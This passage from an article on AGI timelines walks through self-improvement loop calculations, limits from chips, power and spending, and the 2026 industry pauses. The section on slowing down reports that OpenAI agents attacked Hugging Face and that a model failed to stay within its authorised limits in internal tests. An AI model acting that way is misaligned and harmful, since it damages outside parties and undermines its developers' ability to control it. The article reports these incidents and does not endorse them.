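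- *b* is how much extra research effort a company gets when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *c* is how many points the AI gains when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate 6.5, so a 10% improvement is worth about 0.65 points.

If the result is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips. Since *a* × *c* is 6.5, this requires *b* to be more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it meets this condition only if it raised Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

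Suppose a researcher finds a way to make algorithms 10% more efficient. The table follows the improvements that result from it.

| Extra research effort per index point | Original improvement, then the next three rounds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10%, 5.9%, 3.4%, 2.0% | Fades, after adding up to about 24% |
| 15.4% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Continues at the same rate |
| 20% | 10%, 13%, 17%, 22% | Accelerates |

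Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has recently risen by about 9% for each point that models improved. They based this on reports from Anthropic's employees that AI made them four times as productive, and compounded that gain over the 16 points that the company's models had improved since February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. They think the employees overestimated the benefit, so the true figure could be lower.

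A loop that fades can still have a large effect. In the first row, the original improvement more than doubles before the effect dies away. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that isn't yet self-sustaining.

The bigger uncertainty is that 9% is an average over a period when AI was improving quickly. If the fourfold gain had come from only the last eight points instead of all 16, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Their calculation came out in September, before METR's report. It is a better argument against claims that the explosion had already started than against a forecast for 2028.

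Even a strong self-improvement loop takes time, because a company has to train, test and deploy each new AI system before it makes extra research possible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay. If each round multiplies the improvement by 1.3 and takes six months, the improvement in the sixth round, after three years, is 4.8 times as large as the original. If a round takes three months, the same period fits 12 rounds, and the last improvement is 23 times as large as the original. Both loops are self-sustaining, but only the faster one would look much like an explosion by 2029.

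The loop could also run out of things that AI is good at improving. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth, followed by slowdowns whenever the remaining parts are too hard for AI to improve. They also think AI progress may accelerate in easily checked work, such as mathematics and programming, well before it accelerates in everything else. In that case, AGI by 2029 would require the gains to spread to other kinds of work.

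Experts and superforecasters disagreed even before this year's acceleration. In an August 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### Chips, electricity and money

AI has improved partly because companies use much more computing power each year, and they can't keep increasing it at the same rate forever. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. For some years companies can make up the difference by devoting a larger share of their chips to the largest training runs. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024, so it could do this, but it would have to run fewer of the experiments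 that produce better algorithms.

Electricity is already a constraint. Heath Terry, who leads technology research at Citi, estimated in Citi's *AI’s Mid-Year Review* (2026) that the Western world would build about 15 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026, up from 11 the year before, but needed about 25. He blamed shortages of power, workers and electrical equipment, and expected the gap to widen. Memory, storage and processors were scarce too. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an Economist article that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

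Money will eventually be a harder limit. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Three more years of growth at that rate would take their spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, nearly 4% of today's world output, and by 2031 it would be more than 11%. Investors might pay for that if AI were already doing a large part of the world's work. Otherwise, growth in spending has to slow around the end of the decade, probably sooner.

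People usually reply that better algorithms can make up for slower growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or even ten. Their figure of 6.5 is a rough guide to how many points AI would gain on the Epoch index each year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms 3 times as efficient each year | Algorithms 10 times as efficient each year |
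|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 17 points | 25 points |
| 2-fold | 12 points | 19 points |
| None | 7 points | 15 points |

On the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, AI would keep improving at about 40% of its usual pace even if training runs stopped growing. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Some of the best ideas also help only very large models, so some future discoveries would be of little use if training runs didn't get bigger. By one estimate, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

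AGI by 2029 is still possible despite these limits. Companies have already ordered many of the chips and started many of the buildings they will use over the next two years, so growth should stay fast for part of that time. The limits matter more if AGI doesn't arrive by then. Someone who expects computing power to grow quickly until about 2029 and slowly afterwards should give each of the next few years a higher chance of AGI than each year of the 2030s. This is a good reason for a forecast to have an early most likely year and a much later median.

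### Slowing down on purpose

Some AI companies also chose to slow down in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until late August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after more incidents, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

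These pauses were too short to change a forecast for 2029 much. Suppose that AGI would arrive in mid-2028, 18 months after the end of 2026, if everyone worked as fast as possible. A two-month pause across the industry would delay it to about September 2028. Developers would have to work at less than half speed for the whole period to push it past 2029. A pause can also delay progress by less than its full length, since researchers can keep analysing results and rivals can keep training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only weeks after the planned release of the model it had shelved.

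Some proposals would go much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was admitting evaluators, which slows development only if they find a problem and the company acts on it. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, so American companies are unlikely to face a compulsory slowdown soon, though another serious incident might change his mind.

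The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume development "as fast as technically feasible", so they leave all of this out. They are useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs to know what would happen if it didn't, but they don't predict when AGI will arrive. Suppose Farah gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at full speed, and a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of AGI by then to 20%. Her overall chance of AGI by that date is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Someone who shared her views about the technology but thought a slowdown was twice as likely would say 32%.

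Whether withholding a release delays the date of AGI depends on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system, so a company that built AGI in 2028 and kept it private until 2031 would delay that date by three years. This would not delay the AI Futures Project's date, because a company can use a private system to do its research.
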